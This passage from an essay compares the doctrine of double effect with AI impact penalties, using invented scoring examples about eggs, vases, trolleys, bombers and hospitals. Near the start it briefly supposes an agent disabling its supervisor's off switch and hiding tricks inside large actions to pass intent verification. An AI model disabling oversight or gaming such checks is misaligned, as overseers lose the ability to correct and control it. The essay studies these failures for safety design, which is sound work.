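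Turner's essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proposes a check against such tricks called "intent verification". The agent incurs an extra penalty for any action in its plan that doesn't make the agent's original goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Obscuring people's vision doesn't help to paint cars, so it fails the check. Turner concedes that the simplest version may be too strict, and that an agent could hide a trick inside a large action such as "go to the store and buy food".

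Intent verification is the closest that impact research comes to examining what an agent's actions are for, but it works almost the opposite way from double effect. It passes an action because the action serves the agent's goal, whereas under double effect, a harm is hardest to justify when it is useful. Disabling the off switch serves the goal very well, so it would pass intent verification, and Turner relies on the main penalty to prevent it.

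### Would a perfect reward make the distinctions coincide?

So far the designers and the agent have had different aims, which might explain all the disagreement. Turner's essay considers a reward that captures the task-setter's aims exactly, including how much each thing matters. It says that nobody would then complain of "impact", because the agent would just be doing what people want. A reader objected that the agent might still have large impacts, though desirable ones, and Turner agreed.

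A perfect reward would help. The agent would lose more by disabling the supervisor's switch than it could gain by reaching the goal, so it would leave the switch alone. It would take eggs from the right carton. People noticing their pink cars would add to its reward, so it would no longer be indifferent to them.

But an AI can value an effect without aiming at it. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if the cars are pink and another 5 if people notice, but loses 1 for the work of painting. Painting the cars then scores 14. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the intended effects are those that, if guaranteed, would leave the AI with no reason to paint. If the cars were going to turn pink anyway, people would notice them, and doing nothing would score 15. Guaranteeing the paint is therefore enough by itself. If people were going to believe their cars were pink whatever the AI did, doing nothing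 would score only 5, and the AI would still paint. So the AI intends the paint but not the noticing, even though it wants both. It would intend the noticing as well only if pink cars that nobody saw were worth no more than the 1 point it loses by painting them.

A more serious gap concerns unavoidable harms. In one example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a self-driving car splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles, and every road to its destination has puddles. They point out that users may accept such a system once they realize the effect is unavoidable, and that in this case one can't say the machine's objective conflicts with what people value.

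To the task-setter, the splash is much like the broken eggs. Both are unwelcome in themselves, and each is necessary for its task. If necessity is enough to make something a task effect, both are task effects, although Saisubramanian and colleagues would call the splash an unavoidable negative side effect. An impact penalty doesn't distinguish them either. Suppose the journey is worth 50 and the splash has a deviation of 0.3, the same values as for the omelette and the eggs earlier. Although both effects are penalized, the car drives whenever β is below about 167, and the robot breaks the eggs over the same range.

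Double effect distinguishes the broken eggs from the splashed pedestrians. The robot has to break the eggs to do its task, but the car's journey would go just as well if the pavements were empty and nobody got wet. This difference would remain even with a perfect reward, because it doesn't come from a conflict between the passenger and the car. A passenger who took the wheel would be both task-setter and agent, so there would be no such conflict, but they would still splash people without intending to.

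With a perfect reward, adding an impact penalty would also count the splash twice, since the reward would already include the harm to pedestrians. The car might then refuse a journey that the passenger would think worth making even after properly considering the pedestrians. Turner expects a perfectly aligned agent to remain aligned under the penalty and simply do smaller things. That may be true of the actions it still takes, but declining to act can also be a mistake.

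Finally, an agent with a perfect reward may still have incomplete knowledge. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that side effects can occur even when an agent pursues the right objective. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor because it mistook her hair for dust. Self-driving cars in Boston, sensibly programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move, because the cars lacked the information that edging forward could startle the birds.

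If the Florida machine was unaware that it was spreading the mess, double effect's distinction between intended effects and byproducts doesn't cover the mess, because the machine neither intended nor foresaw it. In impact research, the mess is still a side effect, because the machine caused it and it was neither part of the task nor needed for it. A penalty can discourage it only if the designers have a way to measure it and the machine can learn what leads to it.

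## Does the line depend on how effects are described and valued?

When an agent pushed a box into a corner, it seemed to intend to clear its path but not to trap the box. That conclusion depends on counting moving the box and trapping it as two effects. If they are one effect, the agent intended to trap the box. The doctrine of double effect has the same difficulty with harms closely tied to the means, which philosophers call the closeness problem.

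The standard example is a craniotomy. A fetus is stuck in the birth canal, the woman will die unless it is removed, and the doctor crushes its skull to get it out. Defenders of double effect have traditionally held that the doctor intends the death as a means. But the woman would be saved even if the fetus survived, because only the size of its head matters to the rescue. The doctor could therefore claim to intend a smaller head and merely foresee the death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart accepted such claims and saw no difference in intention between a craniotomy and an emergency hysterectomy on a pregnant woman. Philippa Foot thought them ridiculous. In her example, explorers trapped in a flooding cave use dynamite on a large man stuck in the exit, then explain that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him.

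In his 1980 Oxford lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett extended the point to the terror bomber. The bomber needs the enemy government to believe that its civilians are dead. His plan would still work if they only seemed dead until the war ended. So he can say that he intends them to appear dead and merely foresees that they will die.

William FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, gives the obvious reply that the bomber makes the civilians appear dead by killing them, so the killing is an earlier step in the same plan. FitzPatrick explains that this reply isn't enough, because the bomber can answer that his earlier step was only to hit the civilians hard enough to leave them looking dead.

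Ward and colleagues' formal definition doesn't settle the argument, because it gives different answers for the same raid depending on how the causes are drawn. Suppose the bomber scores 10 if the enemy surrenders and loses 1 for flying (the figures are invented). In one diagram, the bombs cause deaths, the deaths cause still bodies, and the still bodies cause surrender. If the deaths were guaranteed, he could stay home and score 10 instead of 9, so he intends them. In the other diagram, the bombs cause deaths and still bodies separately, and only the still bodies cause surrender. Guaranteeing the deaths would no longer bring surrender, so he would still fly, and the deaths are a side effect.

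McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the bomber's view the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent intends only what they believe is minimally necessary for their end. Very few ends strictly require anyone to be dead or hurt. Someone who pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley needs his bulk on the track but doesn't need him to be injured. If the narrow conception is right, double effect rules out almost none of the acts its defenders want it to rule out.

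### Tying the harm to the means

One way to block the bomber's excuse is to treat inseparable effects as one. On this view, crushing the skull is killing the fetus, since the doctor doesn't have to do anything further to kill it. But Simon Fitzpatrick (not the William FitzPatrick quoted above) explains in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (2014) why this goes too far. Suppose a bystander turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. The bystander doesn't have to do anything further either, so by the same reasoning turning the trolley is killing the man. Yet many defenders of double effect want to count his death as a byproduct.

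An inevitability test has the same fault, because the tactical bomber may be certain that civilians near the factory will die. A test of logical entailment is too weak, because crushing a fetus's skull does not logically entail its death.

William FitzPatrick proposes to compare states of affairs instead of actions. The trolley's change of direction causes the man's death on the side track, but the two are distinct. The destruction of the large man's body in the cave doesn't cause his death in that way; it constitutes it. On this account, an agent who knows that an intended state of affairs constitutes a harm can't intend the first without intending the second. (He leaves out cases where the link is a convention. A teacher who gives a failing grade, knowing that the university's rules make the student ineligible for financial aid, may intend only the grade.)

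This test handles the clear cases well. The craniotomy and both versions of the terror bomber's excuse fail it, while the tactical bomber and the bystander pass. It also allows that someone who cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him, knowing that he will bleed to death the next day, can intend the wound without intending the death, because the two are separate events. FitzPatrick admits that there are gray areas between the cave and the knife, but says that we can still tell the clear cases apart.

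That is a fair answer about borderline cases, but the test has trouble with cases that are not borderline in time. If a bomber obliterates a whole district to kill one fighter, FitzPatrick holds that the bomber intends the deaths of everyone in it, because destroying an area constitutes destroying its occupants. If a surgeon removes a cancerous uterus with a fetus inside, FitzPatrick holds that the surgeon doesn't intend the fetus's death, because the removal and the death involve different objects. But a district and the people in it are different objects too. The bomber could say that he intended to destroy only the ground and the buildings, and only a decision to describe the area as including its people seems to rule this out.

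Closeness is also a problem for self-defense, the case that started the doctrine. McMahan imagines a defender whose only protection against a lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to stop the attacker and not to kill him, but they can't if burning someone is too close to killing him for the defender to intend one without the other.

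Lawrence Masek keeps a strict notion of intention and avoids the word "close". He holds that an agent intends an effect if it is the agent's end or if the agent believes it belongs to the causal sequence leading to that end. Masek places the large man's injuries on the sequence that stops the trolley, and the death on the side track on a separate branch. Simon Fitzpatrick finds this notion of a causal chain rather vague. The vagueness matters because the deaths in the terror bombing are on the sequence in one of the two diagrams and on a branch in the other.

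### Quinn's direct agency

Warren Quinn gave up trying to show that the agent intends the harm. According to Alexander Pruss (2020), this was partly because Quinn thought the traditional doctrine would implausibly permit the craniotomy. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Quinn replaced intended harm with what he called direct agency. Agency is direct when the agent deliberately involves someone in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and the involvement contributes to harming that person. Agency is indirect if the agent intends no such involvement for the victim, or if the intended involvement doesn't contribute to the harm.

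Even if the terror bomber doesn't intend anyone's death, he intends his bombs to hit the civilians, and that is enough. The doctor involves the fetus in the operation because its head is in the way. The man on the side track, by contrast, contributes nothing to the bystander's plan, which would have gone better without him.

Quinn held that, other things being equal, harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. He reasoned that someone who acts directly treats the victim as available for their purposes, which is an offense in addition to the harm. His principle does not prohibit direct agency, because a large enough benefit can still justify it.

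| Case | Narrow intention | William FitzPatrick's test | Quinn's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber who needs only apparent deaths | foreseen | intended | direct |
| Craniotomy | foreseen | intended | direct |
| District destroyed to kill one fighter | foreseen | intended | indirect |
| Knife wound in self-defense, death a day later | foreseen | foreseen | direct |
| Trolley turned onto the side track | foreseen | foreseen | indirect |

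The two repairs agree about the cases that prompted them but disagree about the third and fourth rows. William FitzPatrick develops the disagreement with another example. A bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city because the enemy government doesn't know it is empty and will believe that thousands have died. At the last minute he learns that the residents have come back, and he bombs it anyway. His plan makes no use of the residents, so his agency is indirect, though the raid looks very much like terror bombing.

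Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that direct agency doesn't escape the closeness problem. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he lies to Sam to get him to drive to a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the road and will kill him. This is direct agency, because Jack deliberately involves Sam in something that serves his purpose and leads to Sam's death. Yet the death looks like a byproduct, since Jack needed only Sam's absence. The definition could require that the harm come from the same aspect of the involvement that serves the purpose. But then the terror bomber's act wouldn't be direct agency either, because only the civilians' *seeming* dead served his purpose. A definition that includes the bomber's act but excludes Jack's would have to specify how close the connection between the harm and the useful aspect must be.

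This seems to me the most damaging objection to Quinn's view, though one could also accept that Jack is using Sam, since he wants Sam to leave and sends him down a deadly road to achieve that.

McMahan's objections concern the scope of Quinn's principle. A court that summons someone for jury duty involves them in its plans and restricts their liberty, which is direct agency but hardly objectionable. Quinn therefore applied his principle only to acts that would violate a right regardless of the agent's intention. McMahan responds with a case in which someone who hopes to inherit a fortune asks a rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. The chance is one in a million, but lightning does strike him. The request violates no right, so the restricted principle provides no special objection to it.

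In McMahan's own version, an act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent strictly intends an effect on a person that

- is itself bad for the person,
- is bad for the person under another description that the agent believes applies, or
- is, as the agent believes, sufficient in the circumstances for a significant harm or a high probability of one.

Duty, consent or the victim's guilt can cancel the objection. An agent can no longer escape the objection by picking a harmless description of something they know to be harmful, which largely fixes the description problem. The objection applies to the terror bomber and the doctor, but not to the man who bombed the repopulated city, since he strictly intends no effect on the residents.

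Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, keep Quinn's distinction but limit it to cases where some harm must occur for the sake of a good, no lesser harm would achieve that good, and the agent foresees the harm. In these cases, other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency. They also replace Quinn's rationale, which depends on a right the victim already has, with an appeal to an independent right against being used in this way. If people have this right, the greedy nephew can violate it without violating any other, which would answer McMahan's example. Appealing to this right doesn't by itself settle whether Jack used Sam or only moved him out of the way.

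The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged. The proposed repairs make it harder to excuse a harm by renaming it, but a programmer still couldn't apply them to an arbitrary list of effects without first deciding how to divide up the effects.

### Does spilled egg white belong to breaking eggs?

Designers of impact penalties have to make the same decision when they exempt an effect by name. Suppose a kitchen robot may break eggs without penalty. It breaks one carelessly, and some of the white runs onto the stove and leaves a permanent stain. Whether the exemption covers the stain depends on the features the designer used to describe the kitchen. If the only feature is whether the egg is whole or broken, the stain doesn't count as a change. If a second feature records whether the stove is clean, the stain is a separate change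 and is penalized.

Without an exemption, the description still affects the size of the penalty. For example, under relative reachability with γ = 1, a robot might be able to reach every combination of features at the start but be unable to mend an egg or clean the stove. If the two features are whether the egg is broken and whether the stove is dirty, breaking the egg neatly leaves two of the four combinations within reach, while breaking it messily leaves one.

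| Features | d for a neat break | d for a messy break |
|---|---|---|
| Egg only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Egg and stove | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

If the egg is the only feature, a robot that throws it at the wall gets the same score as one that cracks it into a pan, so no value of β gives the robot a reason to be careful.

Describing effects in finer detail can soften the verdict under double effect but make an impact penalty harsher. It helps the terror bomber because it separates the deaths from the apparent deaths he needs, and double effect is more lenient toward byproducts. It works against the careless robot because it separates the stain from the exempt breakage, and the penalty applies to side effects. A designer therefore shouldn't borrow a closeness test to decide what an exemption covers. If a surgical robot had permission to crush a skull, William FitzPatrick's test would count the death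 as part of the permitted effect. Under double effect, that is a reason to hold the surgeon to a stricter standard, but it would remove the death from the penalty calculation.

Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, warn designers against describing everything in as much detail as possible, because this exposes the agent to irrelevant differences. An agent forecasting demand for an online shop shouldn't model every customer separately when broad totals would do. Coarser features might also help in chaotic environments, but Lindner and colleagues see two limits to this. Small disturbances can grow until they affect the coarse features too, as with the weather. And an advanced system may do better by changing its own features, in which case the designer no longer controls how coarse they are. An exemption for "broken eggs" would then apply to anything the system had come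 to classify as a broken egg.

### Can a penalty ignore which changes are bad?

Adding more features doesn't help if the penalty weighs them all equally. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where a penalty on the mass of waste can favor a toxic reaction over a harmless one. Suppose that two reactions make the product equally fast, but one releases 1 ton of poison and the other releases 3 tons of oxygen. The penalties are β and 3β, so the plant chooses the poison at every β above zero, if it runs at all. Recording poison and oxygen as separate features doesn't change this choice if the penalty per ton is the same for both. If a ton of poison has a weight of 10 and a ton of oxygen a weight of 0, the penalties become 10β and 0, and the plant chooses the oxygen. These weights come from a judgment about poison that can't be derived from the size of the change.

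Lindner and colleagues conclude that a deviation measure needs some notion of the value of a change. They write the leading measures in one general form:

d(s; b) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over sources of value, such as auxiliary goals, Vₓ(s) is how good state s is for source x, wₓ is its weight, and f turns the difference into a penalty. A designer can put a preference for clean air into the weights or the values. Doing so accurately for every state the plant might reach is an open problem, and trying to do so brings back the risk of a misspecified reward, which the penalty was supposed to reduce. They add that a penalty that ignores value also discourages unexpected benefits. If the plant found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would count against using it.

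The original hope was that designers wouldn't need any of this, because "change as little as possible" might have a simple core that someone could define or a system could learn from a manageable number of examples. The size of a change could then stand in for how bad it is because, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, the status quo may already suit people. That is plausible for a living room full of vases, but much less so for a system choosing among unknown reactions at a chemical plant, where nobody has arranged the alternatives and the smallest change may be the worst.

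The dilemma about pink paint arose because the designer wanted to exempt some consequences and not others. The chemical plant is a harder case for a measure without values, because things go wrong there even with no exemptions. Such a measure could still have a more modest use, which is to bring a plan's large effects to people's attention and let them judge. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. But the measure would still have to identify the right effects. If it ranked them by mass, it would put the oxygen above the poison.

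### What people call intentional

The doctrine of double effect relies on values from the start, because it applies to effects already judged harmful. It then distinguishes these harms by how they are related to the agent's plan, and that relation shouldn't depend on how bad the harm is. If people's disapproval of an effect leads them to say the agent intended it, the intention can't also explain their disapproval.

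Joshua Knobe tested this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He gave people in a Manhattan park a short story about the chairman of a company. A vice president proposes a program that will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally.

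The chairman's plan has the same structure in both stories. He would still start the program for the profit if the effect on the environment were going to happen anyway, so by Ward and colleagues' definition he intends neither the harm nor the help.

When Simon Fitzpatrick wrote in 2014, there was still some debate about whether the effect was real. Many Labs 2 (2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, found the same asymmetry with thousands of participants. The explanation is less settled. Perhaps moral disapproval biases the way people describe an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a track worker to save a rare wildflower. Readers may feel that this person intended the death, though they would call the same death a byproduct if the diversion saved five people.

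Richard Holton offered an explanation on which people aren't making a mistake, as an older version of the encyclopedia's entry reports. He held that a person violates a norm intentionally by knowingly breaking it, but complies with one intentionally only by trying to comply. The chairman knowingly violates a norm against harming the environment, but he isn't trying to follow a norm in favor of helping it. On this account, people use "intentionally" in a sense that includes more than ends and means, as English judges do with oblique intent.

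Under either explanation, a designer would have trouble teaching a system the double-effect distinction by collecting labels. Suppose annotators judge 100 harmful byproducts and 100 beneficial ones at Knobe's rates. This is only an illustration, since one story is too little evidence to establish such rates. If one person judged each effect, about 82 harmful and 23 beneficial effects would be labeled "intentional", all wrongly by the double-effect standard. Taking the majority answer of many people would be worse, because nearly all the harmful effects would get the label and nearly none of the beneficial ones would. A system trained on those answers would learn to recognize bad effects and report them as intended.

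That might be tolerable for an impact penalty. A designer who wants to know which side effects people object to could use such labels, though asking people directly would be simpler. It would be much worse for a rule about harmful means, because every serious byproduct would tend to count as a harmful means, and the tactical bomber would be classed with the terror bomber.

Questions that avoid the word "intentional" might reduce the problem. Annotators could say whether the agent's plan would still have worked if the effect hadn't happened, or if the victim had been somewhere else. Simon Fitzpatrick gives some reason to think that people already consider something close to the second question. He compares closeness, strict intention and direct agency as theories of how ordinary people judge trolley cases, and argues that a version of Quinn's direct agency theory fits the evidence best. He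 takes its core to be whether the plan needed the victim's involvement. He also suggests that people's unconscious judgments in such cases may differ from what they say when asked about intention.

A designer could test any wording with Knobe's method, by giving annotators pairs of stories that differ only in whether the byproduct is good or bad. If the answers still differ within a pair, the labels partly reflect what the annotators think of the effect.

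## Do the two rules treat an intended effect in the same way?

A well-scaled penalty lets a kitchen robot break eggs, which it does on purpose, but stops it from breaking a vase as a byproduct. Double effect seems to do the opposite, because it is stricter about intended harms than about foreseen ones. A reader who equates task effects with intended effects, and side effects with byproducts, will conclude that each rule is lenient where the other is strict.

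Most of this reversal comes from comparing different kinds of effect. Double effect applies only to harms, so it doesn't restrict a cook who breaks their own eggs and harms nobody. An impact penalty applies to all changes, including good ones. If a robot repairs a cracked window, the repair doesn't need to be justified by double effect, but a measure that counts gains as well as losses may still penalize it.

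Double effect, like an impact penalty, counts avoidable side effects against an action. It doesn't excuse a person who breaks a neighbor's vase by taking a shortcut that saves two steps. An impact penalty also applies to the task's intended effects, unless the designer has exempted them.

| Effect | Double effect | Penalty without exemptions | Penalty that exempts whatever the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
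| Harmless means, such as breaking one's own eggs | no restriction | costs β · d | free |
| Harmful means that the task requires | hardest to justify | costs β · d | free |
| Avoidable harmful byproduct, such as a broken vase | not permitted | costs β · d | costs β · d |
| Unavoidable harmful byproduct, such as splashed pedestrians | permitted if proportionate | costs β · d | free |

The two rules treat an effect in opposite ways when a task requires a harmful means and the designer has exempted necessary effects from the impact penalty. Suppose a lender tells an AI to collect a debt, and the debtor won't pay unless the AI frightens them. Frightening the debtor is necessary for the task, so it isn't a side effect on Krakovna's definition, and the exemption removes the penalty for it. Under double effect, the fear is a harm that the AI uses as a means, which is the hardest kind to justify.

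### What a scaled penalty keeps

Without exemptions, the comparison depends on which conditions of double effect the formula still includes, and that depends partly on how the designer sets β.

| Condition | β fixed in advance | β lowered until the agent does its task |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is permissible | absent | absent |
| The harm is neither an end nor a means | absent | absent |
| The good is in proportion to the harm | present, but measured by the size of the change | absent |
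| The agent minimizes foreseen harm | present | present, but weaker for damaging tasks |

Under the first condition, some acts are wrong whatever their effects. Peter Cataldo's version, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the "moral object" of the act to be good or at least not intrinsically immoral. An impact penalty compares two states of the world, so how the agent got from one to the other doesn't affect the penalty. If a household robot reads its owner's diary and puts it back exactly where it was, the room is the same as before and the penalty is zero. In the formula of Krakovna and colleagues, the task reward depends on the agent's action as well as the state, so a designer could subtract reward for reading diaries. But the designer would have to think of diaries first, and the general penalty was meant to avoid the need to list such cases.

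The conditions about intention and means are missing too. Suppose an AI controls the equipment on a railway line and earns 50 for stopping a runaway trolley from killing five workers. It has two plans. It can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. Or it can open a trapdoor in a footbridge, so that a heavy man falls onto the line and his body stops the trolley. Each plan kills one person. Suppose also that the deviation measure counts only losses and gives both plans d = 0.3 (all these figures are invented). With β = 100, the scores are

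side track: 50 − 100 × 0.3 = 20

trapdoor: 50 − 100 × 0.3 = 20

Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI will act, but it has no reason to prefer one plan over the other. Changing β doesn't break the tie, because it changes both scores equally. If the trapdoor plan did slightly less damage to the railway, bringing d down to 0.29, it would score 21 and the AI would drop the man.

Double effect distinguishes the two plans because the AI needs the man on the bridge but has no use for the worker on the side track. Quinn's test gives the same answer, and it does not depend on whether the AI intends the man's death or only his fall. The scores are equal because d depends only on the state that each plan leads to, not on whether a death helped to bring it about.

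### β as a price

The impact penalty keeps a rough form of double effect's proportionality condition, which requires the good to be large enough to make up for the harm. The agent will cause one unit of deviation whenever doing so gains it more than β units of reward.

Cataldo lists five things that the Catholic tradition weighs under this condition: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. A penalty covers only some of these. It accounts for certainty, because an agent that maximizes its average score loses a tenth as much for a 10% chance of breaking a vase as for breaking it. The baseline accounts for dependence, because harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count as a deviation from it. But the penalty uses the size of a change as a proxy for how bad it is, and it leaves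 out obligations to prevent harm. If doing nothing is the baseline, a nursing robot that leaves a patient lying on the floor gets no penalty, because the patient would have stayed there anyway.

Critics of double effect object that the proportionality condition is vague, and that when people apply it, more specific moral principles determine the verdict. The penalty weight β is exact, but someone has to choose it, and the same principles would have to guide that choice.

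A large enough benefit can also outweigh the penalty. If dropping the man through the trapdoor would save machinery worth 1,000 units, the plan would score 970, and the AI would drop him. Traditional double effect forbids this whatever the machinery is worth. The secular version in effect penalizes harm more heavily when it is a means than when it is a byproduct.

### Walzer's double intention

The usual four conditions don't clearly require an agent to minimize harm. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argues that they permit too much without such a requirement. His example comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to clear cellars in a French village. The safest method was to throw in a bomb before looking. But some of the cellars held civilians, so Richards and another man shouted down first. At one cellar they had shouted twice and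 were about to pull the pins when a young woman answered. She and her family had been too frightened to reply sooner.

On Walzer's reading, the standard conditions would have let Richards throw his bombs without warning. Clearing the cellars was a legitimate military activity, the deaths of civilians would have served no purpose of his, and the balance of harm and benefit would probably have been acceptable over time. Yet Walzer thinks that by shouting a warning, Richards did no more than we expect of a soldier. Walzer therefore requires a double intention. The agent must aim only at the acceptable effect and also try to reduce the foreseeable harm, "accepting costs to himself".

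An impact penalty does something similar. The agent will give up as much as β units of reward to avoid one unit of deviation. If a warning lowers reward by 5 units and expected deviation by 0.1 units, the agent will give the warning whenever β is above 50.

The penalty then affects the two railway plans differently. If the AI can warn the worker on the side track in time, nobody dies, and the plan scores 50 minus a deduction for the warning. If it warns the man on the bridge, he steps off the trapdoor and the trolley kills the five workers. So the AI has a reason to warn the worker but not the man whose body it needs. An agent can often remove a harmful byproduct and keep its plan, but it usually can't do the same with a harmful means. A penalty can therefore indirectly steer an agent away from harmful means if the agent has another plan whose harm it can avoid.

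Walzer doesn't think anyone can state exactly how much risk soldiers must accept for civilians, since this depends on the target, the urgency and the available technology. As a rough limit, he says soldiers should accept more risk up to the point where any further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or make losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, which made their bombing more precise but put them in more danger. Walzer doesn't think the Free French had to send squads on foot instead, because such raids had little chance of succeeding repeatedly.

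In 1943, British and Norwegian planners chose a ground attack on a plant at Vemork, Norway, that made heavy water for German atomic research. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and a smaller group then destroyed the plant without losses. When the Germans resumed production under heavier guard, American planes bombed it, killing 22 civilians. Walzer thinks that double effect seems to justify the bombing at that stage, but that its unrevised form would have justified bombing from the start.

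In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest β that still lets the agent complete its task. This rule sets almost the same limit as Walzer's, because the agent gives up as much as it can, short of failing, to protect its surroundings. But Walzer adds in a footnote that due care and proportionality are separate tests. Even after soldiers have taken the greatest possible care, the probable civilian losses may be too high for the value of the target, and then they must call off the attack. The 2020 rule can never require the agent to abandon its task, because if the agent refuses, the designer treats β as too high and lowers it.

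Suppose a kitchen's only stove is faulty, and cooking an omelette on it would burn the kitchen down. The omelette still earns 50, but d is now 0.9. With β fixed at 100, cooking scores −40, so the robot doesn't cook. Under the 2020 rule, the designer lowers β to just under 56, and the robot makes the omelette and burns down the kitchen. This problem didn't arise in the gridworlds where Krakovna and colleagues applied the rule, because every task there was worth doing.

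Lowering β also reduces the penalty for all other damage. Breaking a vase, with a deviation of 0.2, would carry a penalty of 20 units at β = 100 but only about 11 at the lower setting, so the robot would now break it for a shortcut worth 12. A task that requires more damage needs a lower β, which leaves everything else less protected. A designer who wants to apply both of Walzer's tests has to fix β before knowing what the task will involve, and accept that the agent may be right to do nothing.

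### Harms that a surgeon may intend

Double effect doesn't rule out every harmful means. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist causes pain by probing a tooth so that the patient can say where it hurts. Mangan's third condition would forbid both if it applied to every harm, because each uses harm as a means to a good end. The encyclopedia calls it a misinterpretation to think that intending any harm is wrong in itself. It describes the doctrine as a restriction on certain grave harms, such as killing, and emphasizes proportionality and the search for less harmful alternatives.

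A surgical robot under an impact penalty might also amputate. If saving the patient earns a reward of 50 and the lost leg has a deviation of 0.3, the operation scores 20 at β = 100. But the robot would score the same 20 if it took the leg from an unwilling passerby whose tissue could save the patient. Unlike the passerby, the patient benefits from the operation and has agreed to it. In its discussion of pain relief for dying patients, the encyclopedia notes that consent doesn't fit naturally under proportionality, which concerns harms and benefits. Consent isn't in the penalty formula either, so a designer would have to make the reward depend on it.

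Some defenders of double effect go further in allowing harmful means. Gould's *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* discusses Alison Hills's view that it is bad to intend harm as an end but need not be bad to intend it as a means to some good. Gould finds this view perplexing for a defender of the doctrine, since it seems to violate the third condition, and reports that Hills uses it to defend even the terror bomber. Her claim is plausible for the surgeon, but applying it to the terror bomber removes the distinction that most people wanted the doctrine to explain.

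Traditional defenders also approve of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades, because they hold that he only foresees his death. The encyclopedia argues that this is hard to accept. Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade to save others, we would say that person intended the harm to him. The soldier's body shields his comrades in the same way in both cases. It seems that his own act is admirable because he chose the sacrifice himself, and neither the four conditions nor β · d takes account of that choice.

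### Does intention affect what is permissible?

The equal scores for the two plans in the railway case are a fault only if the AI may carry out one plan but not the other. Many philosophers think this is so, but they disagree about whether the agent's intention explains the difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1999 that intention bears on how we should judge a person, not on whether their act is permissible. Scanlon develops her argument in Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*.

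Thomson imagines a dying patient in great pain who wants the only drug that will relieve it, even though it will also kill. Specialists in palliative care say that opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly, so the case is artificial. One doctor might give the drug to stop the pain by causing death, and another to stop the pain while knowing that death will follow. Thomson thinks it absurd that only the second doctor may give it. A doctor who hates the patient and relishes the death has a serious moral fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor.

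In an example that Scanlon adapted from Thomson, a military commander asks the prime minister whether a planned raid is permissible. The raid would destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, and the deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. Scanlon thinks it would be odd for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander would be aiming at the deaths.

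But Scanlon agrees that terror bombing is wrong, and explains this without mentioning intention. In war, soldiers may use deadly force only for a military objective, with enough care and without disproportionate civilian losses. Killing civilians isn't a military objective, even if it would end the war sooner, so a terror raid has no justification. The plant is a military objective, but bombing it is permissible only if destroying it is enough to justify the raid, without counting any gain from demoralizing the public.

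Scanlon applies the same reasoning to a hospital. One patient needs all of the available medicine to survive, and five others could each survive on a fifth of it. The hospital may give the medicine to the five. Suppose instead that the five need organ transplants and will get the first patient's organs if that patient dies untreated. The hospital may not withhold the medicine for that purpose. Scanlon argues that people have a special claim to their own bodies, so the benefit of using someone's organs can't excuse the hospital from treating them.

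If Scanlon is right, a penalty needn't depend on intentions, but the usual formula can still give the wrong score. Suppose a hospital AI earns 50 for saving the five patients, and the first patient's death has a deviation of 0.3. With β = 100, withholding the medicine from the first patient scores 50 − 30 = 20, whether the five receive that medicine or the first patient's organs. On Scanlon's account, the 50 shouldn't count in the organ case, so that plan should score −30. The designer would need to correct the reward rather than the penalty, by specifying which benefits may justify which harms.

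That would be difficult, and Scanlon admits that he has no full statement of the rule. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back toward the five workers, so turning the trolley saves them only because the trolley hits a man and stops. Many people find this permissible, although the man's body stops the trolley just as the body of the man on the footbridge would. Loop is a problem both for double effect and for a rule that nobody may justify a death by the benefits of using someone's body. Scanlon also leaves open whether intention itself ever makes an act wrong.

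### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

Defenders of double effect can reply that Thomson's patient doesn't have to wait. Other people can urge the doctor to give the drug without urging the doctor to kill, and the doctor is then responsible for giving it with a permissible intention. This reply removes the strange practical consequence, but it still implies that an act can be impermissible without giving anyone else a reason to stop it.

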